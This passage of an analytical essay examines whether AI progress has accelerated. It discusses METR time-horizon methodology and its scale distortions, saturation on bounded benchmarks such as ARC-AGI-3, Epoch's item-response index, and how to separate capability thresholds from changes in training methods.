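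The November score makes a jump with no change in slope less likely. Fable 5 was about 6 points above an extension of Anthropic's earlier trend line, and Fable 5.2 was about 12 points above it. After a jump alone, the gap should have stayed at about 6 points. If Epoch's scale did not shift in the meantime, Anthropic's progress probably sped up, although one model is not enough to say by how much.

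### When the units stretch

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model has a 50% probability of success. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a steady doubling time appears as a straight line. The method assumes that each doubling of human completion time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

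*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly increased as tasks went from about 2 to 30 minutes long, but rose almost steadily with length elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This can create a break without any change in the underlying rate of improvement. If the first tenfold increase requires only a quarter as much improvement as the second, models that improve steadily will complete it four times as fast. But this distortion should produce fast growth and then a slowdown as horizons pass 30 minutes. It can't easily explain an acceleration that continues well beyond that point.

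Other errors affect the horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. METR may have used stronger human testers for harder tasks, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

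An error that affects only recent models is more serious for a break test. A note by METR (2026) describes a correction that lowered some recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months. The correction is too small to explain a large speed-up, but it could affect a claim based on the last two or three models.

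The choice of scale matters less for a true break than for a gradual acceleration. A smooth change of scale, such as using perplexity instead of its logarithm, can turn a curve into a straight line. But it multiplies the slopes immediately before and after a break by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. If the slope of log-perplexity changed sevenfold at a single point, the slope of perplexity would too. Fithian's distortion, however, can create a break because the relation between task length and difficulty changes quickly around 2 and 30 minutes.

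### A rapid rise on a bounded test

The limits of a 0% to 100% scale make scores speed up as they leave the bottom and slow down as they near the top. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

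Suppose that an AI's odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, grow by the same factor every month. If the score starts at 1% and reaches 75% after eight months, the odds must roughly double each month:

| Months after launch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 42% | 60% | 75% |

The score gains one point in the first month and 18 in the seventh, although the odds grow at a constant rate. A test for a break in the trend would easily reject a single straight line for these scores. The score's growth must also slow as it approaches 100%, even if the underlying ability keeps improving at the same pace.

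The real scores could have followed this path, but we can't tell from the launch and November results alone. Scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than on the standard one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Plotting that result in the same series as the standard scores would make a later, stronger model look like a setback.

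Epoch's mathematics index tries to remove the effect of the boundaries. It models the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. A steady increase in $\theta$ then produces an S-shaped rise on each question, as in the table. Including questions of many difficulties lets the index keep rising after models have mastered the easy ones. Whether progress in $\theta$ looks steady still depends on the assumption that this formula describes all the questions.

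### Progress that speeds up and thresholds that models cross

More data on release dates would help measure a change of pace but could not establish a phase transition, because that requires comparing systems of different sizes, and a release date does not measure size. Successive models are also not independent. Researchers can repeat a grokking experiment with new random seeds, but they have only one record of AI progress from 2022 to 2026. A bootstrap can generate artificial histories, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions.

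A threshold claim is about the cause of a change as well as its date. The claim is that something changes once models reach a certain level of compute, loss or ability. If so, different companies should see the change at about the same level, even if they reach that level in different years.

The two breaks that nostalgebraist describes do not fit this pattern. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index sped up when its best model scored about 129, while Anthropic's sped up at a different time, when its best model scored about 147. A training method that the companies adopted at different times explains this more easily than a threshold on the index does, although two companies are too few to rule out a threshold in some other quantity.

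To distinguish between these explanations, a company could train models of different sizes with its 2025 methods and another series with its 2026 methods, then measure both on the same tests. If the newer methods improved models of every size, the methods would account for the faster pace. If both series changed abruptly at the same amount of compute or the same loss, that would be good evidence of a threshold.
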